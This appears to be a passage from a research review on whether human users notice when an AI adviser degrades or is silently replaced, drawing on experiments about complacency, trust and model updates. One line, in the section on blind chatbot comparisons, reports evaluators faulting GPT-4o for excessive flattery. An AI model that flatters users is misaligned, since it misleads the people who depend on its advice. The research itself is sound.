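Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, compared two kinds of feedback given to people identifying targets with an automated aid. The aid's reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time. One group of ten people received feedback on the aid's performance, and another group of ten received feedback on their own. Feedback on the aid led people to adjust their estimates of its reliability sooner, especially when the change was large and long-lasting. It had no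 detectable effect on their trust ratings or task performance, but with only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on either.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a later experiment, found a similar split between performance and trust. Participants received immediate feedback on their performance with the aid, and that performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Their trust instead depended on how reliable the aid had been at the start and then declined in both groups, so trust ratings alone would not have shown when the aid changed.

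### Are falls harder to see than rises?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to judge an aid after using it, whereas participants in the experiments above judged it as they went along. They reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces, though the researchers had drawn the boxes themselves. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% and then 90% for one group, fell from 90% to 80% and then 70% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. Afterwards, participants rated on a five-point scale how much the system had changed.

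Participants who saw reliability rise gave ratings 1.37 standard deviations (Cohen's d) more positive than those who saw no change, while those who saw an equally large fall gave ratings only 0.50 standard deviations more negative. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the rising group would give a higher rating than a random person from the unchanged group 83% of the time, and a random person from the falling group would give a lower one only 64% of the time. All participants had to judge, for every image, whether the system was right.

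The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, though it would be a problem for anyone who relies on users to report a decline. Furuya's students identified falls slightly more often than rises of the same size, and direction had no significant effect on how long they took. In Honeycutt's study, the asymmetry may have arisen because people whose system stayed the same already suspected a slight decline, which would have put their ratings close to those of people who saw a real one.

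Honeycutt and colleagues also varied what participants expected. They told about half of them that the system would learn from their corrections, and paused the task for 45 seconds between rounds, as if the system were updating. The others had no reason to expect an update. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much change they reported, so expecting an update did not noticeably help. But people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether it was getting better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remembered errors better after correcting them.

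Whether accuracy rose or fell had no significant effect on trust. This would make sense if participants judged the system on the whole session, because they all saw exactly 18 errors in 90 images. But after a fall, the last round's 70% accuracy would be a better guide to how the system would do on the next image than the 80% average.

### What these experiments supply

All of these tasks are easier than noticing a quiet change in an AI used at work. The phone-screen inspectors knew what they were looking for, and they had just finished a training phase that showed them the aid's normal reliability. A doctor's sense of how a diagnostic system used to perform comes from months of seeing patients, and the doctor never learned what happened to many of them.

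Changes were also common in the experiments. The aid got worse in two-thirds of the phone-screen scenarios, so someone who pressed the button on a hunch would usually have been right. Where changes are rare, as in the last example with Dr Brandt, false alarms would far outnumber real drops in reliability, and most people would probably stop reporting.

Participants also saw their 100 cases in quick succession, whereas a doctor might see as many over several weeks, with other work in between.

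Perhaps the largest difference is that Tan's participants had to verify every output, which is the work that an advisory system is supposed to save. People who check only some of the advice see fewer of its errors, and complacency can make them check even less when the system has been performing well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people took extra care after a visible failure, but this soon wore off. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These were single defects rather than a lasting fall in reliability, and the second figure comes from only six people. But a system whose reliability has fallen from 90% to 80% is still right four times out of five, so most of its errors will follow correct advice.

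## What happens when advice that people have come to trust turns bad?

Most people who use an AI system at work do not watch for it to get worse. They have other things to do, and after months of good advice they have little reason to study each new recommendation. Researchers call it complacency when a person checks the system less than its error rate warrants, and automation bias when a person makes decisions by following the system's advice instead of checking it.

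Automation bias can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. A doctor makes an error of omission by discharging a frail patient without support because the readmission system raised no warning. A doctor makes an error of commission by treating a patient for diagnosis y because the screen shows y, even though the findings point to x. When the system becomes less reliable, users have more chances to make both kinds of error.

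### Missed faults in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it caught) stayed low or stayed high throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

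After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine had become much worse at catching its failures than people with the alternating routine. They caught 33% of failures, compared with 82% for the alternating group. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

So the failures were not hard to see, but people missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. This is another reason to be careful with the detection experiments on phone screens and robot arms, where participants had only one task.

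The simulator experiment measured how many individual failures people miss. It did not test a quiet change directly, because nobody used a routine that was good for a long time and then turned bad. But a user has to see individual failures before noticing that they have become more common.

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research that followed and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it from the task a machine is handling to the ones they must do themselves. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

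Advice can also take the place of searching for evidence. A doctor with an adviser starts from a diagnosis instead of gathering evidence first, and may stop looking as soon as something fits it. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who looked at information that contradicted the advice and followed the advice anyway, apparently because they had not taken in what they saw.

Even when users notice an error, a long good record makes bad luck the most likely explanation. This reasoning is sound at first. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 1% chance that her system's reliability has fallen from 90% to 80%. An error is twice as probable after the fall, so each one doubles the odds that the fall has happened. Two errors in a row raise the chance of a fall only to 4%, and four in a row raise it to 14%. She is right to attribute the first two to luck, but it would be a mistake to forget them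 and start again from 1% at the next error. Few people keep a running total, as the cumulative-sum test does, for a system they believe is working.

### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. People with several tasks cannot watch everything, and they should look least often at whatever fails least often. In his view, researchers can call someone complacent only if that person checked less than an ideal observer would have in the same position.

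Suppose a clerk uses an AI system to process invoices. Checking one result takes three minutes, and an error that gets through takes 40 minutes to put right. If the system is 95% reliable, the clerk has to check 20 results on average to find one error, which takes an hour. That is longer than it takes to put the error right, so the clerk sensibly stops checking. If reliability then falls to 80%, finding an error takes only 15 minutes of checking, and the clerk should check everything. But a clerk who has stopped checking may not notice the drop.

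A sensible policy therefore includes some checks that are not worth the effort for the case at hand, made only to find out whether the system has changed. Making fewer checks delays detection. An observer who checks a random tenth of cases needs about 230 cases to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, while one who checks every case needs 62 at the same rate of false alarms. At 20 cases a week, that is nearly 12 weeks instead of three.

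Moray's objection explains part of the result from the flight simulator. A routine whose reliability keeps changing deserves more attention than a steady one, so people who watched it more closely may have been using their time well. But some people in the steady condition had a routine that was poor throughout and left them more failures to find than the alternating routine did, so they had at least as much reason to look. If the two steady groups were the same size, their average of 33% means that the group with the poor routine caught at most 66% of failures, even if the other group caught none. Sensible use of time does not easily explain why this is still below the 82% caught by people with the alternating routine.

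### A chess assistant that got worse

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how people respond when the quality of an AI assistant's advice changes midway through a task. They asked 100 people who knew the rules of chess to solve 30 puzzles with the assistant. For half, it gave good advice 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last ten. For the other half, the order was reversed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes the changes in the team's studies as coming "without notice".

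Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*. In each chess puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, and then kept their move or changed it. Good advice was the best move a chess program could find, and bad advice was its seventh-best, which always put the player at a disadvantage. After each puzzle, participants learned whether their final move was advantageous, gained or lost five points, and rated both the AI's ability and their own. A final score above 40 earned a cash prize.

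Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data from the 50 people whose assistant got worse.

| Puzzles | Reliability of the advice | Advantageous final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The moves that participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the participants had not become worse at chess. The group whose assistant improved did not have the same drop in the last ten puzzles, so harder puzzles do not explain it either. In the first five puzzles after the switch, participants did about as well as if they had followed every suggestion, which would have produced good moves 20% of the time on average.

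Not all of this loss was avoidable. A player who finds a good move unaided 30% of the time, for example, can expect to score only about 30% once the assistant turns bad, even if they notice at once and ignore it. For that player, 32.8% would be a full recovery. Liu also found that only 4 of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse (8.3%) regained at least 90% of their earlier score. But they had achieved those earlier scores with the help of a good assistant. Someone who had scored 70% would have needed four good moves in the last five puzzles, when the assistant offered about one. Liu's measure therefore combines the loss of good advice with the harm of continuing to follow bad advice.

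Participants improved somewhere between the first and tenth puzzle after the switch, without knowing that a switch was possible. This was not obviously slow, since even a perfect observer would need about seven puzzles to detect a fall from 80% to 20%, or about four if one false alarm per 100 puzzles were acceptable.

Participants also had incomplete feedback, because they learned whether a suggestion was good only if they followed it. If they played a different move, they learned only about that move. A participant who became suspicious and stopped following the advice would have lost the clearest evidence about whether the suspicion was right.

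According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the chess study, poor advice also lowered people's self-confidence, and that self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Chong and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's failures and go on relying on it. If this happens outside the laboratory, some users of a worsening system will react to the change by concluding that their own skill has declined, without attributing the change to the system.

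### Adapting without noticing

Chess players who made better decisions in the last five puzzles may have realised that the assistant had changed, but their moves cannot prove it. After each puzzle, Chong and colleagues asked players how good the AI was, not whether it had changed. Players who become warier after losing points will follow less advice after a run of losses, whether or not they think the AI has got worse. Some players may just have judged each suggestion separately and rejected moves that looked bad. The improvement could also be partly due to the particular puzzles that came last, since each of the two periods contained only five.

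Another experiment measured what people said about an aid separately from what they did with it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images made of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten images, participants rated how much they trusted the aid.

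Average trust did not change in either group. But when participants disagreed with the aid, they became more likely to switch to its answer in the group where it improved (by about 2 percentage points per block) and less likely in the group where it got worse (by about 3 points per block). Neither trend was statistically significant alone, though the difference between them was. The accuracy of final answers followed the aid's reliability much more clearly.

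People could produce this pattern without learning anything, even though it looks like unconscious learning. Suppose a person is sure about half the images and unsure about the rest, and gets 95% of the first half right and 55% of the second. When the aid disagrees, this person switches to its answer 10% of the time if sure and 60% if unsure, and these rates never change.

A perfect aid disagrees only when the person is wrong, and 90% of those cases are images the person was unsure about, so the person switches to the aid's answer after 55% of disagreements. An aid that is right half the time and makes random errors disagrees equally often about images the person was sure and unsure about, and the person switches after 35%. Reliance drops by 20 points because more of the disagreements are about images the person was sure about, even though the person's opinion of the aid and way of using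 it have stayed the same.

People can therefore rely less on advice that has got worse without noticing the change, so a drop in reliance does not necessarily mean that users have spotted a problem. They get some protection from bad advice by already having an opinion and being unwilling to give it up when they feel certain. That protection depends on forming the opinion first, as Holland's participants did because they had to commit themselves before they saw the recommendation, whereas many AI systems show their answer first.

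### Wrong advice among right advice

Having one's own answer first is only a partial defence. Liu also analysed two studies in which people made each of 24 judgements twice, before and after seeing AI advice that was wrong in five cases. In one study, 244 people judged art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made dermatological judgements.

| | Art | Dermatology |
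|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 33% | 15% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |

The last two rows are the most worrying because, in both studies, people gave up correct answers at least as readily as they corrected wrong ones. The cases where the AI was wrong may have been harder, which would make the comparison unfair, but there is no sign here that people could tell good advice from bad. Participants in the dermatology study changed their minds less often, so they lost less to wrong advice and gained less from right advice.

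Individual differences in the art study suggest the same thing. Participants who did better on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42). A user who resists bad advice may therefore have noticed that it is bad or may resist advice in general, and only their performance when the advice is good can distinguish the two.

A habit of following advice can go from helping people to harming them if the adviser becomes less reliable. Suppose the art participants' own answers were also correct about half the time in the other 19 cases. With an AI that was right 79% of the time, their habits would then have improved their overall accuracy by about eight percentage points. If the AI's reliability fell to 54%, the same habits would gain them nothing, and below that they would do better without the AI.

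Bad advice does not always have much effect. In a trip-planning study that Liu also reanalysed, 258 people were right 47.3% of the time before seeing wrong advice and 45.7% afterwards. All of these errors were isolated ones in a system whose overall quality did not change, so they show the harm each additional error may do but not how people respond as errors accumulate.

### Losing trust and regaining it

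Some quiet changes are temporary. A provider may introduce a fault and then repair it, and users who had reduced their reliance would benefit from increasing it again. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw questions, a simulated AI system's answers and its stated confidence in each answer. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants said whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result.

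Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and it was more confident when it was right. One group saw 60 questions like this. A second group saw ten, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 normal ones. After the five errors, the second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group. They also judged 78% of the answers correctly, against 89%, and earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Given how the researchers generated the confidence levels, the best possible strategy would be right about 91% of the time, so the first group came close to the maximum.

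A further experiment varied the number of confident errors. The results below cover the questions after the errors, divided at question 40.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
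| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no clear effect on bets. After five errors, participants' judgement of when to believe the system was almost back to normal by the last 20 questions, but the amounts they bet on it had not recovered at all.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust, but the bets measure it only roughly. Participants could bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet reflects doubt about whether they were reading the system correctly, or general caution after losing money. Some caution was justified, because nobody had told participants that the run of confident errors would not return, and a system that has produced one such run might well produce another. But the reasons for caution weakened with every normal question, and after 45 of them the bets should have recovered at least partly.

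Bets also fell in both subjects when the researchers mixed trivia with mathematics and inserted confident errors in only one. They averaged 5.0 cents in the affected subject and 5.4 cents in the other. Users of a general-purpose chatbot might similarly become wary of its cooking advice because its arithmetic has become worse.

Trust can also fail to rise when an adviser gets better. Dalhousie University describes an earlier experiment by Holland's laboratory in which an aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Users' trust fell throughout, even after the aid had stopped making mistakes. Their accuracy still improved as the aid did, according to Holland and colleagues, so they were probably still using its advice even as they reported trusting it less.

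The laboratory's explanation is that people who start with a poor aid soon decide that its recommendations are not worth considering, and then stop checking whether it has improved. Participants received no feedback on their answers, so they had no other way to find out. The aid's initial reliability seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers started a new group at 70% reliability, trust did rise as the aid improved.

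*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the laboratory's later experiment, found that even with feedback, trust depended on how reliable the aid had been at the start. People whose aid had fallen from 100% to 50% reliability still reported more trust than people whose aid had risen from 50% to 100%.

Neither complacent nor disillusioned users check the advice. A complacent user follows bad advice and eventually suffers for it, as the chess players did, but a disillusioned user who ignores good advice usually never learns what following it would have achieved. This may be one reason trust is harder to regain than to lose. In a separate study of people designing trusses (the frameworks that support roofs and bridges), Carnegie Mellon University researchers also found that confidence in an AI teammate changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well.

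This asymmetry does not always hold, though. Honeycutt's participants reported a rise in accuracy more strongly than an equal fall. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, trust declined over one series of cases that included AI errors but stayed fairly stable over another.

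## Can users tell that one model has been replaced by another?

When a provider swaps one model for another, the new model may write in a different tone, take longer to answer or go wrong on different cases, as well as make a different number of errors. These other changes should make a replacement easier to notice than the falls in reliability that researchers simulated with phone screens and chess puzzles. The most direct test is *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), which switched people between two real face-recognition models and asked them after each task whether the model had changed.

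### Searching for Civil War soldiers

In the experiment, 252 people looked for other pictures of people shown in portraits from the American Civil War. For each search, a model listed the most similar faces in a database of historical photos, and the participant looked through the list. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the software chose at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and one from 2021. From the second search on, participants said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous search or different.

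With the same settings, the old model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the new one 20. Average precision, which is 1 when all the correct matches are at the top of the list and falls as they appear lower, was 0.41 for the old model and 0.79 for the new one.

Yet participants were right in only 48.87% of the 1,764 comparisons. They answered "different" 56.98% of the time when the model had changed and 61.62% of the time when it had not. These are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so

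d′ = z(56.98%) − z(61.62%) = 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12.

A negative d′ means that false alarms were slightly more common than hits. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the margin of error runs from about −0.24 to 0. The true value could be zero, but it is unlikely to be high enough to be useful.

Mohanty and colleagues report that participants were significantly better at identifying changes (57% right) than at recognising that the model had stayed the same (38% right). Response bias explains this difference, because participants answered "different" in about 59% of all comparisons. Someone who gave that answer at random at the same rate would be right about 59% of the changes and only 41% of the non-changes. The published percentages also imply that the model had changed in about 56% of comparisons, so a participant who always answered "different" would have been right more often than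 the average participant.

### The cues that participants ignored

For each comparison, participants saw the number of results and the response time of both searches side by side. They could have scored well using the number of results alone. Of the study's 20 photos, 18 produced more than 20 results with the old model, but only three did with the new one. Someone who assumed that any search with more than 20 results came from the old model would have been right about 78% of the time.

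Response time was an even better cue for some participants. Mohanty and colleagues made the old model 12 seconds slower for one group and the new model 12 seconds slower for another, so in those two groups the delay always identified the model. (In the other groups, the delay was random or the same for both.)

Neither cue had a significant effect on people's judgements. This is understandable, because nobody had told participants how the models differed or whether their earlier judgements were right. A person who gets 800 results for one soldier and 12 for the next can reasonably conclude that the first soldier had a more common face.

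Participants relied instead on how accurate each search had seemed. They rated this from −100 to 100, and the further apart two ratings were, the more likely they were to answer "different". Each extra unit of difference, probably one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.5. (One passage of the paper gives the opposite direction, but its conclusions rest on this one.)

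Accuracy was a sensible cue, but a single search gives little evidence of it. Without knowing which model was which, participants gave the new one 34 points on average and the old one 18. The test statistics imply that ratings for the same model had a standard deviation of about 56 points, so a randomly chosen search with the new model would be rated higher than one with the old model only about 58% of the time.

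Much of this variation probably came from the photos. Both models put a correct match at the top of the list for 10 of the 20 photos, and neither found a correct match for another four. So for 14 photos, the top of the list gave little sign of which model had produced it. The photo also changed from one search to the next. Each participant saw one photo twice, once with each model, but not necessarily in consecutive searches.

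The result is therefore strong evidence about people encountering two models for the first time, but weaker evidence about long-term users. The phone-screen inspectors typically had 60 trials to learn what was normal, while these participants had a single search. Someone who had used the old model for a year would know roughly how many results to expect, and might well notice a drop from hundreds to 20. But these participants knew that the model could change at any moment, which users of most advisers have no reason to suspect. The participants did not improve over the seven comparisons, though they had little to learn from without feedback.

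### Better results without noticing

Participants behaved differently with the new model, even though they could not tell when they were using it. They spent 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through 12 fewer results and were more likely to accept a face as a match. The shorter lists account for at least some of this, because they left fewer faces to scroll through. Participants who believed the model had changed scrolled through only two more results and otherwise worked much as before.

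| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches in the list that participants found | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Faces accepted as matches that were correct | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| Wrong faces accepted when the list held no correct match | 25.40% | 27.5% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out much of the benefit because it counts only the matches that the model had put in the list. The old model's own recall, the share of correct matches that it returned, averaged 0.54, and the new model's averaged 0.76. Multiplying these by the figures in the first row suggests that participants found about 30% of all correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. The estimate is rough because averages over different photos may not multiply exactly, but it suggests that the new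 model helped people considerably without their noticing.

The same is presumably true in reverse. If a provider replaced the new model with the old one to save money, users would find fewer matches but have no list of missed matches to alert them.

### When users know there are two models

The experiment imitated Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where people identify soldiers in old photographs. In April 2023 the site added the new model beside the old one, with a button to switch between them. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten active users to investigate ten photos each over two weeks and keep a diary.

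These users knew the old model and could run both on the same photo, which removes two weaknesses of the experiment. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and a combination of both for 19. Several praised the shorter lists, though one enjoyed the old model more because a match might be buried far down the page. One participant saw "little difference between the two".

The users' explanations of the difference conflicted. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the old one to consider everything from beard to forehead. Two suspected the old model paid special attention to soldiers' caps, and another concluded the new one could read text on the photographs. Two felt the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. Comparing the models directly helped most users choose between them but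 did not show them what had changed, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity.

The labels "old" and "new" may also have influenced what these users saw. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied a chatbot's description independently of its ability. Each of its 162 participants read a description that matched, oversold or undersold a model, then worked with that model. The six models came from two families, one of which consisted of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Participants' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. If this applies to replacements, users who are told about a new model could see an improvement that isn't there, while users who aren't told would judge it by the old model's reputation.

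### When the reasons change but the advice does not

Some advisers give reasons for their recommendations, so users might notice a replacement from a change in the reasons. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested this with 1,167 people, who judged either whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. An AI model made a prediction for each case and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it, such as a borrower's credit score and income.

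After 15 cases, Wang and Yin told all participants that the model was being updated. For the next 15, participants in the same experiment received the same predictions, but one group saw the features that the old model would have highlighted, another saw about half of them replaced, and a third saw nearly all of them replaced. Participants then rated how much the model's use of features had changed.

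Replacing the features a model used had at most a modest effect on how much change people reported. In the mushroom task, people who saw nearly all the features replaced reported only 0.20 standard deviations more change than people who saw none replaced, and the margin of error included zero. In one loan experiment, the difference was 0.42 standard deviations when the model moved from irrelevant features, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the changed group would report more change than a random person from the unchanged group 62% of the time. When the model moved from sensible features to irrelevant ones, the ratings did not differ reliably across all participants.

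The effect came mainly from people who had learned how the old model worked. Before the update, Wang and Yin asked three questions about patterns the model had shown repeatedly, such as what it predicted for a mushroom with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. Only 28% of participants answered all three correctly. Among them, the differences between the changed and unchanged groups rose to 0.43 for mushrooms and 0.98 and 0.48 in the two loan experiments. These people may have been more attentive, but their knowledge should also help, because someone who never learned what the old model did has nothing to compare the new one with.

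Noticing the new reasons did not change how often people followed the advice, but in the loan task it did change how much trust they reported. People with a good grasp of the old model reported about half a standard deviation more trust when the features became sensible, and about half a standard deviation less when they became irrelevant. A developer who tracked only how often users accepted recommendations would have missed both reactions.

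Participants who perceived a larger change also tended to think that the model had become more accurate, although the groups in each experiment received identical predictions. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements because new versions of products are usually advertised that way. Since everyone knew about the update, the study shows how people interpret an announced change. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed a quiet one, but the small differences above are probably close to the best detection we could expect.

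### When a better model makes decisions worse

Failing to notice a replacement matters most when the new model makes errors on different cases from the old one. Bansal and colleagues measured the harm with a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so workers could not learn the task itself. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square.

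Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation from Marvin and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects. For the next 75, some workers kept the same version and others got one that was right 85% of the time.

Workers who got a better version of Marvin earned more than those whose Marvin never improved if the update was compatible with what they had learned, but less if it was incompatible. A compatible update might reduce the errors from all blue squares to only small ones, so that every recommendation that was safe before remained safe. An incompatible update introduced errors on objects where Marvin had previously been right.

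Suppose a worker has learned that Marvin is always wrong on blue squares, which make up 20% of objects, and right on everything else. The worker has the answer computed for blue squares and accepts Marvin's advice on the rest, earning an average of 3.2 cents per object. After the update, Marvin is wrong on 15% of objects. These are all blue squares if the update is compatible, while in this example they are all other objects if it is incompatible.

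| What the worker does after the update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old rule | 3.2¢ per object | 0.2¢ per object |
| Accepts everything | 1.0¢ per object | 1.0¢ per object |
| Learns exactly where the new errors are | 3.4¢ per object | 3.4¢ per object |

After an incompatible update to Marvin, the advisory AI, a worker who keeps following a previously perfect rule for when to accept its advice earns less than one who knows nothing about Marvin and always accepts it. A worker who doesn't notice a compatible update loses almost no earnings.

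In this example, the change should be easy to notice. A single error on anything but a blue square would show that the old rule no longer holds, and on average one would occur within about five accepted recommendations. But the worker would still have to learn where the new errors are, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss of earnings to this relearning. The worker would also be slow to discover that blue squares are now safe, because having the answer computed pays the same whether Marvin was right or wrong. The published results cover earnings but not how many workers realised that Marvin had changed.

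Developers can measure this risk before releasing a model. The compatibility score introduced earlier, the fraction of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, doesn't account for differences between users. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility for an individual user, which requires only that the new model make no errors in cases where that user trusted the old one and it was right. By this definition, new errors on younger patients would be harmless for the doctor with the readmission system as long as she still checks the system's predictions for them.

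Incompatible updates also occur outside games. Bansal and colleagues tested six updates to models that predict reoffending, credit risk or deaths in hospital. The least compatible, described earlier, scored 0.40, and the most compatible scored 0.76. Both were updates to models that predict deaths in hospital, but the more compatible one used a small neural network, so a developer cannot tell from the task alone how disruptive an update will be.

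A remedy proposed by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, is to change what the new model learns from. Training normally minimises a loss, which is a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. They add a second penalty for cases that the old model got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old model got right).

With λ = 0, the old model has no effect on training, while with λ = 1, an error counts twice as much if the old model got that case right. Raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of performance at first, but high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the method to individual users, which improved the trade-off much more for some users than for others. Both methods reduce the harm from not noticing an update, but neither makes the update easier to notice.

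### Blind comparisons of chatbots

Users might notice that a chatbot has been replaced because its style changes, a cue that a list of faces does not offer. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, seemed colder to many users. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, tested whether people would feel the same without knowing which model they were using. It had 490 people compare the two models in 850 conversations about personal matters. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied.

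Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but the split was about 408 conversations to 366. If people had no overall preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The evaluators' comments show a clearer difference in style. They described GPT-4o as warmer and more human, but marked it down for excessive flattery in 9% of conversations, compared with 2% for GPT-5.

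People can split their votes almost evenly between two models and still be able to tell them apart. If half of all users love emoji and the other half hate them, a chatbot that uses many and one that uses none will each get half the vote, even though everyone can see the difference. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes a public voting site whose creator told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". Under these conditions, a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Because those people chose to take part and to post, the result is weak evidence about users in general. The creator's reason for removing the formatting suggests that people may recognize a chatbot more readily by its layout than by the quality of its advice.

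*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found similarly small differences when people rated answers to requests for well-being advice. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every measure, but the two did not differ significantly in overall ranking. Raters were somewhat more likely to identify GPT-4o's answers as AI-written. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that people tended to prefer GPT-3.5 to its successor GPT-4o, apparently because the newer model was wordier and less engaging.

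Preference is also a poor guide to accuracy. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 Instant, with the newer model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. The newer model scored lower on several tests, falling from 94.4% to 90.4% on a large set of exam questions. By Siegmund's approximation, a perfect observer who learned the correct answer to every question would need about 140 questions to detect a drop of that size, at one false alarm per 1,000 questions. A user who asked a few questions a day and seldom checked the answers would have little chance of noticing the drop.

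The same work found that a model's score can depend on how people access it. GPT 5.4 Thinking's score on those exam questions differed by 4 points between the chatbot and the interface that programmers use. This complicates the comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5, because Surge AI used the programmers' interface, while the people who complained were using ChatGPT.

People may not notice a bigger difference between models either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents ran on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5, and nobody told the employees which one represented them. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12.

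Employees nevertheless rated the deals as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell the difference. The agents acted alone, so employees judged the results rather than the model's advice.

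None of these comparisons addressed Mohanty and colleagues' question of whether the model was the same one as before. Most also showed people the two models' answers side by side or let them compare the models' results directly. A ChatGPT user whose model changes overnight has to compare today's answer with remembered answers to different questions.

### Replacements in the middle of a conversation

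People behave differently when they know they are using a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who chose to move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing of requests had settled by their last sessions with the old model, but with the new one it varied about as much as a newcomer's. Trying different phrasings could help users find out what has changed, but someone who does not know the model was replaced has no reason to start.

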